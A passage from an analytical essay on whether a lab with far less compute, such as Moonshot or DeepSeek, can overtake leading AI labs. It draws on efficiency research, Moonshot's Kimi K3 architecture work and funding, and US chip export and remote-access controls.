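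The saving also shrinks as the student gets more compute. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used distillation in the strict sense and measured how well each model predicted text. For a student of a given size, distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. With enough compute or data, distillation could not produce a better model than ordinary training, although some students predicted text better than their teachers.

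Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation isn't worth it if a lab has to train the teacher itself and uses it for only one student. A trailing lab can avoid training a teacher while a stronger model is on sale. Once it has gone ahead, it would have to train its own large model and distil it into several smaller ones, as the leading labs do. The leaders therefore already get part of the saving from their own models.

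A better teacher doesn't guarantee a larger compute saving. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised its student's accuracy by 4.3% when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, but by 2.8% when it had trained on 300 billion. Busbridge and colleagues found the same effect and attributed it to the student's limited ability to learn from a much stronger model. So a lab that cut its compute needs by a factor of four by distilling from one frontier model can't count on saving as much from the next.

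### Evidence from 809 models

The break-even rule would be easier to apply if someone had measured how efficient each lab is. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closest. They collected training compute and benchmark scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

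log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The score is a model's result, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score), so ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures what one company does better than others across all its models, and the model effect is the remainder.

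An effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e / 0.79). Microsoft's developer effect of 1.41 makes it about 60 times as efficient as the baseline group of small developers. Nvidia's effect is about the same, and the largest difference between developers is 61-fold. Among a single developer's models, after allowing for compute and release date, one at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

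At the frontier, however, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance. The best model in the first year of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end was GPT-4.5. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two, while shared progress had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The log-odds of the top score rose by 2.5. More compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7 and the change of developer by 0.3. GPT-4.5's inefficient use of its compute lowered them by 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that labs without good access to compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier.

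The regression implies that DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, which is surprising for a lab famous for its efficiency. The same estimate is about 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, which would make DeepSeek roughly a quarter as efficient as the labs it was trying to catch, but these estimates are much too imprecise to rank the labs. One standard error either side of OpenAI's figure gives a range from 1.4 to 79. The regression also excludes reasoning models, including R1, the best-known case of DeepSeek matching a leader with less compute.

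The 61-fold advantage is no more reliable a guide to what a trailing lab could achieve at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues count only the compute that went into the model itself and treat a good teacher model as part of a company's secret sauce. Nvidia's Minitron models are distilled, and Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text that other models had written, so part of their apparent efficiency comes from compute used to train larger models. The biggest gains also came at scores far below what a lab would need to take the lead. For example, the compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold.

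The study is also limited because it relies mainly on one benchmark and ends in March 2025, before labs put most of their effort into reinforcement learning. When the researchers added ten reasoning models, scale explained less of frontier progress but was still the largest factor. They then repeated the analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew to 186-fold, but compute still explained about three-quarters of frontier performance.

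Some of the most important compute figures are outside estimates, because leading labs don't publish them. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10²⁷ operations, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is ten times too high and the rest of the regression stays the same, extra compute still explains 2.1 points of the 2.5-point rise. So the finding that compute dominates at the frontier probably holds, at least for models without reasoning training.

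### Gains that grow with scale

An efficiency gain leaves the ratio between two labs' effective compute unchanged only if it multiplies both by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important gains of the past decade multiplied effective compute by a larger factor for those who used more compute.

The researchers first trained small models with and without well-known improvements, such as better optimizers and ways of encoding word order. Most of these cut the compute needed to reach a given result by less than half, and the benefit did not seem to depend on scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network used for language before the Transformer, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A lab that announces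 separate gains of 2-fold, 2-fold and 2.5-fold therefore can't assume that it has the tenfold advantage it needs.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and compared how fast their errors fell. Each model's avoidable error was proportional to compute raised to a power, −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern Transformers. Because the Transformer's error falls faster, its advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error rate, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolate this factor to 77 at 2017 compute levels, and to 352 at 2023 levels for an early form of the Transformer.

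A method that gives larger gains in larger runs raises the efficiency advantage the trailing lab needs to break even. In an invented example, the leader has 10 units of compute and the trailing lab has 1. A new method multiplies effective compute by three in a run of 1 unit and by six in a run of 10. Both labs adopt it immediately, which brings the leader's effective compute to 60 and the trailing lab's to 3. The ratio between them doubles from 10 to 20, so the trailing lab now needs more than a 20-fold advantage from its other methods to overtake, even though it copied the new one without delay and has as much compute as before.

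A real example is the change in how labs divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. A rule from 2020 favoured larger models, and a rule from 2022, known as Chinchilla, gave more weight to text. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, a lab using the new rule can match a run of 10²⁴ operations under the old one with about 18 times less compute, and a run of 10²⁵ operations with about 46 times less. Measured by the compute needed to match each run under the new rule, the larger lab's tenfold advantage had been worth only a factor of 3.8, because that lab wasted a larger share of its compute. Once both labs switched, the advantage was worth the full factor of ten. This assumes that both had followed the old rule, which is uncertain.

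Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 at the compute levels of notable models. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, the estimated total gain is less than 100-fold.

These are long extrapolations from small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older chips. When the researchers changed the difference between the two powers by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. The study also stops in 2023 and doesn't test data or reinforcement learning. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because both large gains grew with scale in every variation the researchers tried.

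Trailing labs eventually get these gains. A lab whose training compute grows fivefold a year reaches the leader's present scale in about 17 months, and the same method then helps it as much as it helps the leader today. By then, the leader is using the method at an even larger scale.

Newer methods seem to follow the same pattern, at least in part. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek's R1, uses only some of its parameters to process each word. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design doubles efficiency at any scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies that found seven- and 20-fold gains, which increased with compute. If these studies are right, a leading lab with more compute would benefit even more from this design, which is among those that trailing labs have used most successfully.

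Better data may instead favour labs with little compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data was worth a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better designs. They suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because these can absorb poor text without much harm, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once there was enough compute. However, Patel and Han's experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and DeepSeek trained R1 with about 400,000 times as many. A lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute may already have too much compute to benefit much.

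*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past gains may have favoured scale only because the labs looking for them were scaling up, and that developers who expected to stay short of compute might find algorithms that make better use of small runs. Such an algorithm would meet the asymmetry condition, because the leader would gain less from copying it. Export controls give Chinese labs a strong reason to look for one. But most of them are also trying to get more chips, and a method that stopped helping at larger scales would become less useful to them as they succeeded.

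### How often several-fold advantages occur

A several-fold advantage is still possible. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developer, which suggests that large differences are common. If the spread follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one model in seven is at least 4.4 times as efficient as its developer's typical model, and about one in 18 is at least ten times as efficient.

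These odds overstate a trailing lab's chance of overtaking. The spread includes errors in the compute estimates, models tuned for a particular test, and many small models that learned from larger ones. A trailing lab also has to beat the leader's best current model, which is unlikely to be typical. The spread is still evidence that training results are hard to predict, even within one company, and that labs can still become much more efficient.

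R1, which was trained with an estimated tenth of o1's compute, is a more direct example. But OpenAI's own methods would have improved in the four months after it announced o1, by a factor of 1.4 if efficiency triples every year or 2.2 if it grows tenfold. DeepSeek's advantage over what OpenAI could do in January 2025 was therefore about five- to sevenfold rather than tenfold, and smaller still if OpenAI had finished o1 well before announcing it. This is close to the 4.4-fold advantage that a four-month lag implies. An advantage of this size would put a lab ahead of a leader with three times its compute, but not one with ten times.

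A lab with a fivefold efficiency advantage and a tenth of the leader's compute could pull ahead if the leader made a mistake that more than halved its own efficiency. GPT-4.5 may have been such a mistake, since GPT-5 outperformed it with what was probably a smaller training run. But OpenAI released both models in 2025, so rivals had less than a year to take advantage of it.

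## Whether a lab with little compute can find the next advance

If a leader has ten times as much compute as a smaller lab, and the smaller lab uses its compute five times as efficiently, the smaller lab still has half the leader's effective compute. To overtake the leader, it needs an advance that the leader lacks, and it has fewer chips for testing ideas. Catching up would help if having a near-frontier model made such advances easier to find or test.

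### How much compute past inventions took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Barnett chose innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 because both companies had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett calculated the total number of operations used to train all the models in the original paper.

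The totals are surprisingly small. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of the nine did need many chips at once, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

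Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers could have used no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half would also have been possible with only eight H100s. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of better algorithms in rival countries.

That conclusion looks weaker for recent innovations. Eight of the 36 date from 2024. One of them took 2.8 × 10²¹ operations and the other seven took between 6.6 × 10²² and 3.9 × 10²³, so all eight would have exceeded the GPT-2 limit. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used for an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). A lab whose compute grows more slowly than that can run fewer such projects each year. However, researchers with more chips also ran larger experiments, so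 some of the growth may reflect the compute available to them rather than the amount the innovations required.

A trailing lab has enough compute to develop a typical innovation, even if the amount required grows as projected. If Barnett's trend continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, or about a month on 1,000 H100s. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute already has the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s.

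### Paying for the ideas that fail

Barnett counted only published experiments. The totals leave out failed ideas, earlier work that an innovation built on, and most later tests at larger scale. They also leave out reinforcement learning and all unpublished work at closed labs.

A rough calculation suggests that the failures might matter a lot. Barnett estimates that the published experiments behind multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's best-known inventions, took 1.6 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $220,000 at $2 an hour for an H100. MiniMax's estimated $140 million of R&D compute in 2025 would pay for about 650 sets of experiments of that size, and Anthropic's $4.1 billion for about 19,000, but neither company produced nearly that many innovations.

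Yet Epoch AI found that labs, even MiniMax and Z.ai, spend far more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. Most of that money must therefore go to ideas that fail, repeating tests at larger scale, and getting other labs' methods to work. A trailing lab can easily afford the experiment that succeeds, but it is harder to afford all the others it has to run to find it.

Anthropic's budget was about 29 times MiniMax's. Researchers try the most promising ideas first, so the number of good ideas they find grows more slowly than their budget. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, Anthropic would find about 5.4 times as many good ideas as MiniMax. In a race between the two, MiniMax would then make the next advance about one time in six.

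### Four inventions by trailing labs

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, or MLA, in May 2024. A language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the chip's memory has to hold a list of numbers for each earlier token. In long conversations, these lists, called the cache, limit how many users a chip can serve. With MLA, the model learns to compress each list and to recover what it needs from the compressed version.

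Ordinary attention in a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while MLA stores 576. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, this shrinks the cache from about 400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of five H100s, to about 7 gigabytes. But many labs already used a simpler method from Google that would store about 2,000 numbers per token in each layer in a typical set-up. Compared with that method, MLA shrinks the cache by a factor of three to four.

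DeepSeek's other well-known invention, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. This kind of training depends on whether each attempt went better or worse than expected. The usual method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well attempts will go. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) dropped the second model and used the average score of a group of attempts as the expectation. DeepSeek later did the same for R1.

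GRPO keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of three, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook. This can save more than a third of the memory, since training a copy takes more memory than storing it. But the model usually has to make many more attempts at each problem. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO can do about as well if researchers tune it properly, which takes extra compute. GRPO therefore comes closer than most methods to meeting the asymmetry condition, because a lab with plenty of chips could use PPO instead. However, GRPO makes training cheaper without making the trained model much better.

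Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) addresses the same problem as MLA. If a text becomes 100 times longer, ordinary attention makes 10,000 times as many comparisons. A KDA layer instead keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token, letting older information fade, so its work grows only 100-fold. Because this memory loses some detail, Moonshot keeps one layer of ordinary attention for every three KDA layers.

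Only one layer in four still has a cache that grows with the context, so the total cache is up to 75% smaller. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) also report in *Kimi Linear* that their test model generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. They found that it did better on every task they tried than a comparable model with MLA in every layer.

Moonshot later made a small change that sped up KDA, as *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* explains. At each token, the software multiplies the old contents of the memory by factors between 0 and 1. To process many tokens at once, it also has to divide by the product of these factors. When that product was too close to zero, the result was too large for the number format that the chip's fastest circuits use. For Kimi K3, Moonshot kept every factor at or above e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Over a block of 16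 tokens, the result therefore can't exceed e⁸⁰, or about 6 × 10³⁴, which is below the format's limit of about 3 × 10³⁸.

Moonshot's Attention Residuals change how the layers of a model pass on information. Normally, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer receives the total. In a model with many layers, the contribution of any one layer gets diluted. With Attention Residuals, each layer receives a weighted mix of the earlier outputs:

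input to a layer = sum of (weight × output) over all earlier layers

The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well each output matches a pattern the layer has learned. If three earlier outputs have match scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are proportional to e², e¹ and e⁰, so the layer takes 67% of its input from the first output, 24% from the second and 9% from the third. To save memory, Moonshot groups the layers into blocks, and each layer weights the blocks instead of individual layers. K3 has 93 layers in eight blocks.

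*Attention Residuals* (2026), Moonshot's paper on the method, reports that a model with this design does as well as an ordinary one trained with 1.25 times the compute. Raschka's explainer, also called *Attention Residuals*, describes the improvements as "consistent (but modest)" and puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use. If the 1.25 figure doesn't already account for the training overhead, the net gain is about 1.2-fold.

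Of MLA, KDA and Attention Residuals, only Attention Residuals mainly raises the capability a lab gets from a given amount of training. The other two save most when a model is writing long texts. They also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out all its attempts. But savings on serving users can help a leader more than a trailing lab. Suppose, as before, that the leader uses 50 of its 100 units of compute to serve users and the trailing lab uses 2 of its 10. If both halve the compute they need for serving and move the rest to R&D, the leader's R&D compute rises from 50 to 75 and the trailing lab's from 8 to 9. The ratio between them grows from 6.3 to 8.3.

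### What Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain is worth

Kimi K3 combines KDA and Attention Residuals with a sparser mixture-of-experts design, in which only 16 of 896 experts (specialised parts of the network) process each token. According to Moonshot's technical report on K3 (2026), these changes, together with better training methods and data, gave "an approximately 2.5x improvement in overall scaling efficiency over Kimi K2". If the gains multiply, Attention Residuals account for a factor of 1.25 and the other changes together for a factor of two.

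Nobody outside Moonshot has measured this efficiency gain, but it is plausible. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later, so the claimed gain is about 2.5-fold in a year. The older estimate for the field as a whole is threefold a year, and Ho's best guess is tenfold. Moonshot left out gains from later stages of training, so its true rate was probably higher than 2.5. Even so, the figure doesn't show that Moonshot is improving faster than the leaders, because a lab can have a very good year of research and still only keep pace with them.

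Moonshot doesn't seem to think that efficiency can replace scale. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that most open models have stayed at around a trillion parameters, and that the gap to the best closed models will widen if developers improve only the later stages of training. Moonshot's K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Whether these inventions needed a near-frontier model

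DeepSeek developed GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. Moonshot tested KDA and Attention Residuals on models with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The larger Attention Residuals experiment trained each model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²² operations per model, less than 1% of the estimate for R1. A lab far behind the frontier would have had enough compute to run all of these tests.

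Making the inventions work in a large model was harder. genaiassembling describes several problems that became serious with 896 experts. Some experts processed most of the input while others sat idle, and numbers inside the network tended to grow out of control. Moonshot fixed the first problem by improving a method that DeepSeek had developed for V3. A lab learns to deal with such problems by building large models, so this experience is a benefit of catching up, though the leading labs have more of it.

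New training methods may increasingly depend on having a strong model. DeepSeek's experiments with reinforcement learning for R1, for example, succeeded only on its larger models. The next method might need a model that can already complete a week-long project occasionally, since a model that always fails has no successes to learn from. A lab far behind the frontier would then have no model to test the method on.

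This is the best argument that catching up helps a lab make discoveries, but it has two weaknesses. First, a lab can often use a model that another lab built. DeepSeek ran one of its reasoning experiments on a model from Alibaba, and anyone with enough chips can now download and run K3. Second, the leading labs reach each new level of capability first, so they can start looking for methods that depend on it months earlier.

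Catching up may also help in a more ordinary way, by giving a lab a better model to use in its own engineering. Moonshot reports in its launch post that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising the low-level code that runs on its chips. The leading labs, however, have stronger models for such work.

### Gambles, pay and the track record

Ho suggests in Epoch AI's essay that scarcity favours risky ideas. This makes sense, because a lab that is behind has a reason to gamble. Suppose it needs a 2.3-fold efficiency gain to catch up. One idea is certain to give a 1.5-fold gain, while another has a 15% chance of giving a fourfold gain and otherwise gives no gain. The second idea is slightly worse on average, so a leader would normally choose the first, but only the second can put the lab that is behind ahead.

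If five trailing labs each took a different gamble with these odds, there would be a 56% chance that at least one succeeded. So some trailing lab can be quite likely to make a major advance even when any particular one is unlikely to.

A leader can take the same gamble, and although a failure in its largest training run would be very expensive, it can first test the idea at the trailing lab's full scale for about a tenth of that run's cost. OpenAI also took a chance on reasoning models while it was ahead. The four inventions above are useful improvements of the kind a well-run lab makes every year, and they don't look much like successful gambles.

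The leaders also have an advantage in hiring. Ho estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Lower pay lets a trailing lab hire more people for the same money, but each has fewer chips to work with. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Ho guesses that pay is part of the reason.

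Ho's strongest evidence is where past advances came from. Google developed the Transformer, and Google and OpenAI developed the modern language models built on it, the scaling laws that predict how they improve with compute, and reasoning models. Ho counts this as evidence even if the inventions did not strictly require much compute. Barnett's figures suggest that the Transformer didn't. Its inventors needed good ideas and the freedom to pursue them more than they needed chips, and a lab with little compute could offer both. But the experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling rule took about 10²³ operations in 2022, and a rule about large models is hard to find without training many models of different sizes.

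Universities, which have far less compute than DeepSeek, also produced seven of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, including FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention that many labs now use. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett counted for V3, though Barnett warns that this share is probably too high because companies tend to cite their own work. So labs with little compute can invent widely used techniques. But FlashAttention didn't make a university the leader in AI, because everyone else could use it too.

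### How long a published advance stays exclusive

Moonshot published KDA on 30 October 2025 and Attention Residuals on 16 March 2026, but didn't release K3, its first flagship model to use them, until 16 July. Rivals therefore had eight and a half months to study KDA and four to study Attention Residuals before K3 came out. If a new training run takes three months, a leading lab that immediately recognised the value of Attention Residuals could have finished a model that used them by mid-June, a month before K3's release.

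Other researchers did react quickly. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) proposed a modified version in May, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) proposed one that takes less memory in July. By November, another model used both KDA and Attention Residuals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a straightforward version of the full method would have tripled the memory needed for certain intermediate results during training, so the developers avoided the increase by recalculating some of those results.

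Moonshot also published much of what others need to use its methods. The K3 research notes list six code repositories under permissive licences, including fast KDA code and the software that spreads the experts across chips. Moonshot had said it would release the weights by 27 July. On 22 July, vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, announced that it was preparing to support K3 from the first day.

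DeepSeek's inventions spread too, though apparently more slowly. Moonshot used MLA in *Kimi K2* (2025), 14 months after DeepSeek introduced it. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes how Meta, which has compute on the scale of the leaders, used GRPO in its SWE-RL project to train a model that repairs software. That was about a year after *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO. Both delays may have been shorter, since other labs could have used the methods earlier without announcing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they build their models, so outsiders can't tell whether they have copied any of these methods or already had something equivalent.

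Once the leader adopts a published method, the trailing lab loses the relative gain it got from that method. Moonshot found that the benefit of Attention Residuals was consistent across model sizes, so if both labs use them, the ratio between their effective compute returns to what it was.

Keeping the method secret would give a lab some time, but perhaps not enough. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a lab four months behind needs 2.3 times its present effective compute to catch up. To release a model that stays ahead for the next four months, it needs about 5.2 times its present effective compute, which is twice what Moonshot reported gaining in a year. Several labs also tend to have similar ideas at about the same time, so a lab that kept its method secret might soon read about a rival's version. Alibaba and MiniMax have used similar mixtures of attention layers. *Solar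 Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that also uses such a mixture and needs about a quarter of the memory and computation of a model with only ordinary attention. genaiassembling adds that DeepSeek was reworking the connections between layers in the same year as Moonshot.

Publishing also has benefits for a trailing lab. Outsiders write software for its methods and find versions that need less compute, and the lab can use both in its next model. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomes Moonshot's openness because all developers benefit. This is also a drawback for a lab trying to overtake its rivals, since they benefit too.

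Some knowledge stays with the lab even when it publishes its weights. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that nobody can reproduce K3 from scratch, because Moonshot explained how it collected the training data but did not release it. Good data and practice tasks may therefore give a trailing lab a longer advantage than a new network design. A lab can also keep its best models closed, as Ho notes Alibaba has done since mid-2024 while releasing most of its models openly. This slows rivals down only if the lab also holds back the papers that explain how it built those models.

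## Whether catching up brings more chips, money and users

A trailing lab that can't find better methods than the leaders might still overtake them if it got enough compute. Its near-frontier model would attract customers, the revenue would attract investors, and the lab would spend the money from both on chips to train a larger model. This could fail if the lab can't serve the customers, earns too little from them, raises too little from investors, or can't find anyone allowed to sell it the chips.

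Moonshot is a test of most of these steps, because it came close to the frontier with Kimi K3 in July 2026 while it was raising money.

### From customers to capital

K3 attracted more customers than Moonshot could serve. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a Chinese report on Moonshot's plans to go public, says the company reserved its capacity for existing paying customers. LatePost points out that, unlike ordinary software companies, AI companies need more compute for every new customer.

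Leading labs also run short of compute. In September, OpenAI stopped selling new $200 subscriptions because of demand for GPT-6 Astra, according to DoNews' *月之暗面Kimi K3驱动年收冲刺20亿美元* (2026). But OpenAI could still sell a $100 plan, while Moonshot turned away all new subscribers.

Even so, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (ARR), a year's sales estimated from the current rate, grew about tenfold in five months. LatePost puts it at $100 million in early March. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) gives $200 million for April and $300 million for June. Yang's *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that it passed $1 billion in August. Businesses that connect their own software to the model through an API, or programming interface, accounted for 70% of revenue in July, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise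 API revenue hits 70%* (2026).

Investors then put more money into Moonshot, which had hoped to raise $1–2 billion in July and raised $3.5 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) (the headline valuation is in Singapore dollars). China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) also reports a funding round in May and the company's confidential application to list in Hong Kong. By October, the planned listing had moved to the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026).

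| Date | ARR | Funding and valuation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | | Valued at about $4.3 billion |
| March 2026 | $100 million | |
| April | $200 million | |
| May | | Raised over $2 billion; valued at over $20 billion |
| June | $300 million | |
| July | | Raised $3.5 billion; valued at $35 billion |
| August | Over $1 billion | |
| September | | Applied to list, hoping to raise $3 billion |
| October | | Valued at about $50 billion |
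| December (target) | $2 billion | |

The higher valuation let Moonshot raise money while giving up much less of the company. In July, it gave up a tenth of the company for $3.5 billion. At its late-2025 valuation, it would have had to give up about 45% to raise the same sum.

K3 can't explain all of this, because Moonshot's valuation had passed $20 billion two months before K3 came out. Moonshot's earlier models may have contributed, but investors were also keen on Chinese AI companies in general. They valued DeepSeek at around $74 billion, although its revenue for the first seven months of the year was only about 475 million yuan ($71 million). K3's effect is clearer in the oversized July round and the tripling of ARR between June and August.

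The revenue figures come from unnamed people and from a company about to sell shares, and ARR can make a fast-growing business look larger than it is. Z.ai had an ARR of $1.6 billion in August, but its actual revenue for the first half of the year was 954 million yuan, about $142 million. LatePost notes that some companies count only subscriptions and other recurring income as ARR, while others project a year's revenue from all their recent sales. Z.ai and MiniMax have not said which method they use, according to LatePost.

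Moonshot's new funding is also small by the leaders' standards. The May and July rounds together raised at least $5.5 billion. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about seven weeks at its third-quarter rate. Moonshot would use up the same sum in 16 months by staying at a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending, even if Anthropic's spending stopped growing.

Investors offered Moonshot more money than it had asked for, so a prediction by Nathan Lambert looks wrong for that lab so far. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicted that Chinese open-weight labs would be the first to have trouble raising funds, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later.

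### Letting others run the model

Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3, but it released the weights on 27 July, which let other companies run the model on their own chips. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told Krywko that this lets a lab use capacity that others have already paid for. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) identifies at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Most of the chips in such companies' data centres are American, so the export controls that keep these chips out of China don't stop Chinese models from running on them.

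Moonshot earns money from this through K3's licence, which requires a company that hosts K3 commercially to negotiate a separate agreement once it has taken in more than $20 million within 12 months. Yang reports that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about taking a 30% share of their revenue from the model.

An example with invented costs shows when that is a good deal. Suppose a customer spends $100 on K3. If Moonshot serves the customer itself, it pays $60 for compute and keeps $40. If a host with a 30% agreement serves the customer, Moonshot gets $30 and needs no chips. Moonshot therefore earns $10 less on every customer who moves to a host, but $30 more on every customer it would have turned away. It earns more overall if more than a quarter of the hosts' customers are people it could not have served.

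A host that stays under $20 million pays Moonshot nothing, so Moonshot loses the full $40 on any customer who moves there. This risk is serious because hosts compete for API customers, who provide most of Moonshot's revenue. DeepSeek's modest income also suggests that a lab's models can be used worldwide without earning the lab much.

A bigger limitation is that other companies' chips are used to serve the current model, not to train the next one. They help with research only indirectly, by letting the lab move its own chips from serving users to R&D. In the earlier example, the lab uses only 2 of its 10 units of compute for serving, so this could raise its R&D compute by at most a quarter, from 8 units to 10.

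When another company hosts K3, Moonshot also generally can't see how people use it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can see what their users do. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning has made a large user base more valuable for training, because a lab can learn from how people use its products for real work.

### Turning money into chips

The $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised in July would rent about 56,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year at the November price of $7.19 per chip per hour. But most advanced chips are subject to US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened in stages since October 2022. A White House official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

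The Bureau of Industry and Security slightly loosened its controls on chip exports to China in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to export the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. The version in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. The buyer also has to screen remote users.

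The H200 is an older chip, and its usual servers have too little memory for the largest models. A server with eight H200s holds about 1.1 terabytes. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, not counting memory for users' conversations. A lab can spread the model over several servers, but data moves much more slowly between servers than within one, so answers take longer or cost more.

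Nvidia's newer GB300 racks link 72 chips into one system with about 20 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model more than ten times as large as K3. The January rule doesn't cover these racks. Huawei also builds large linked systems, but it is unclear how many it can produce. A Chinese lab could therefore have the same total computing speed as an American one and still struggle to run models of the same size.

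Renting chips abroad solved both problems, since the lab could use the newest systems without importing them. Moonshot relied on rented chips abroad for training and preferred overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation.

A new American rule has restricted this route since 19 November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

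- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
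- Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the customer is American.

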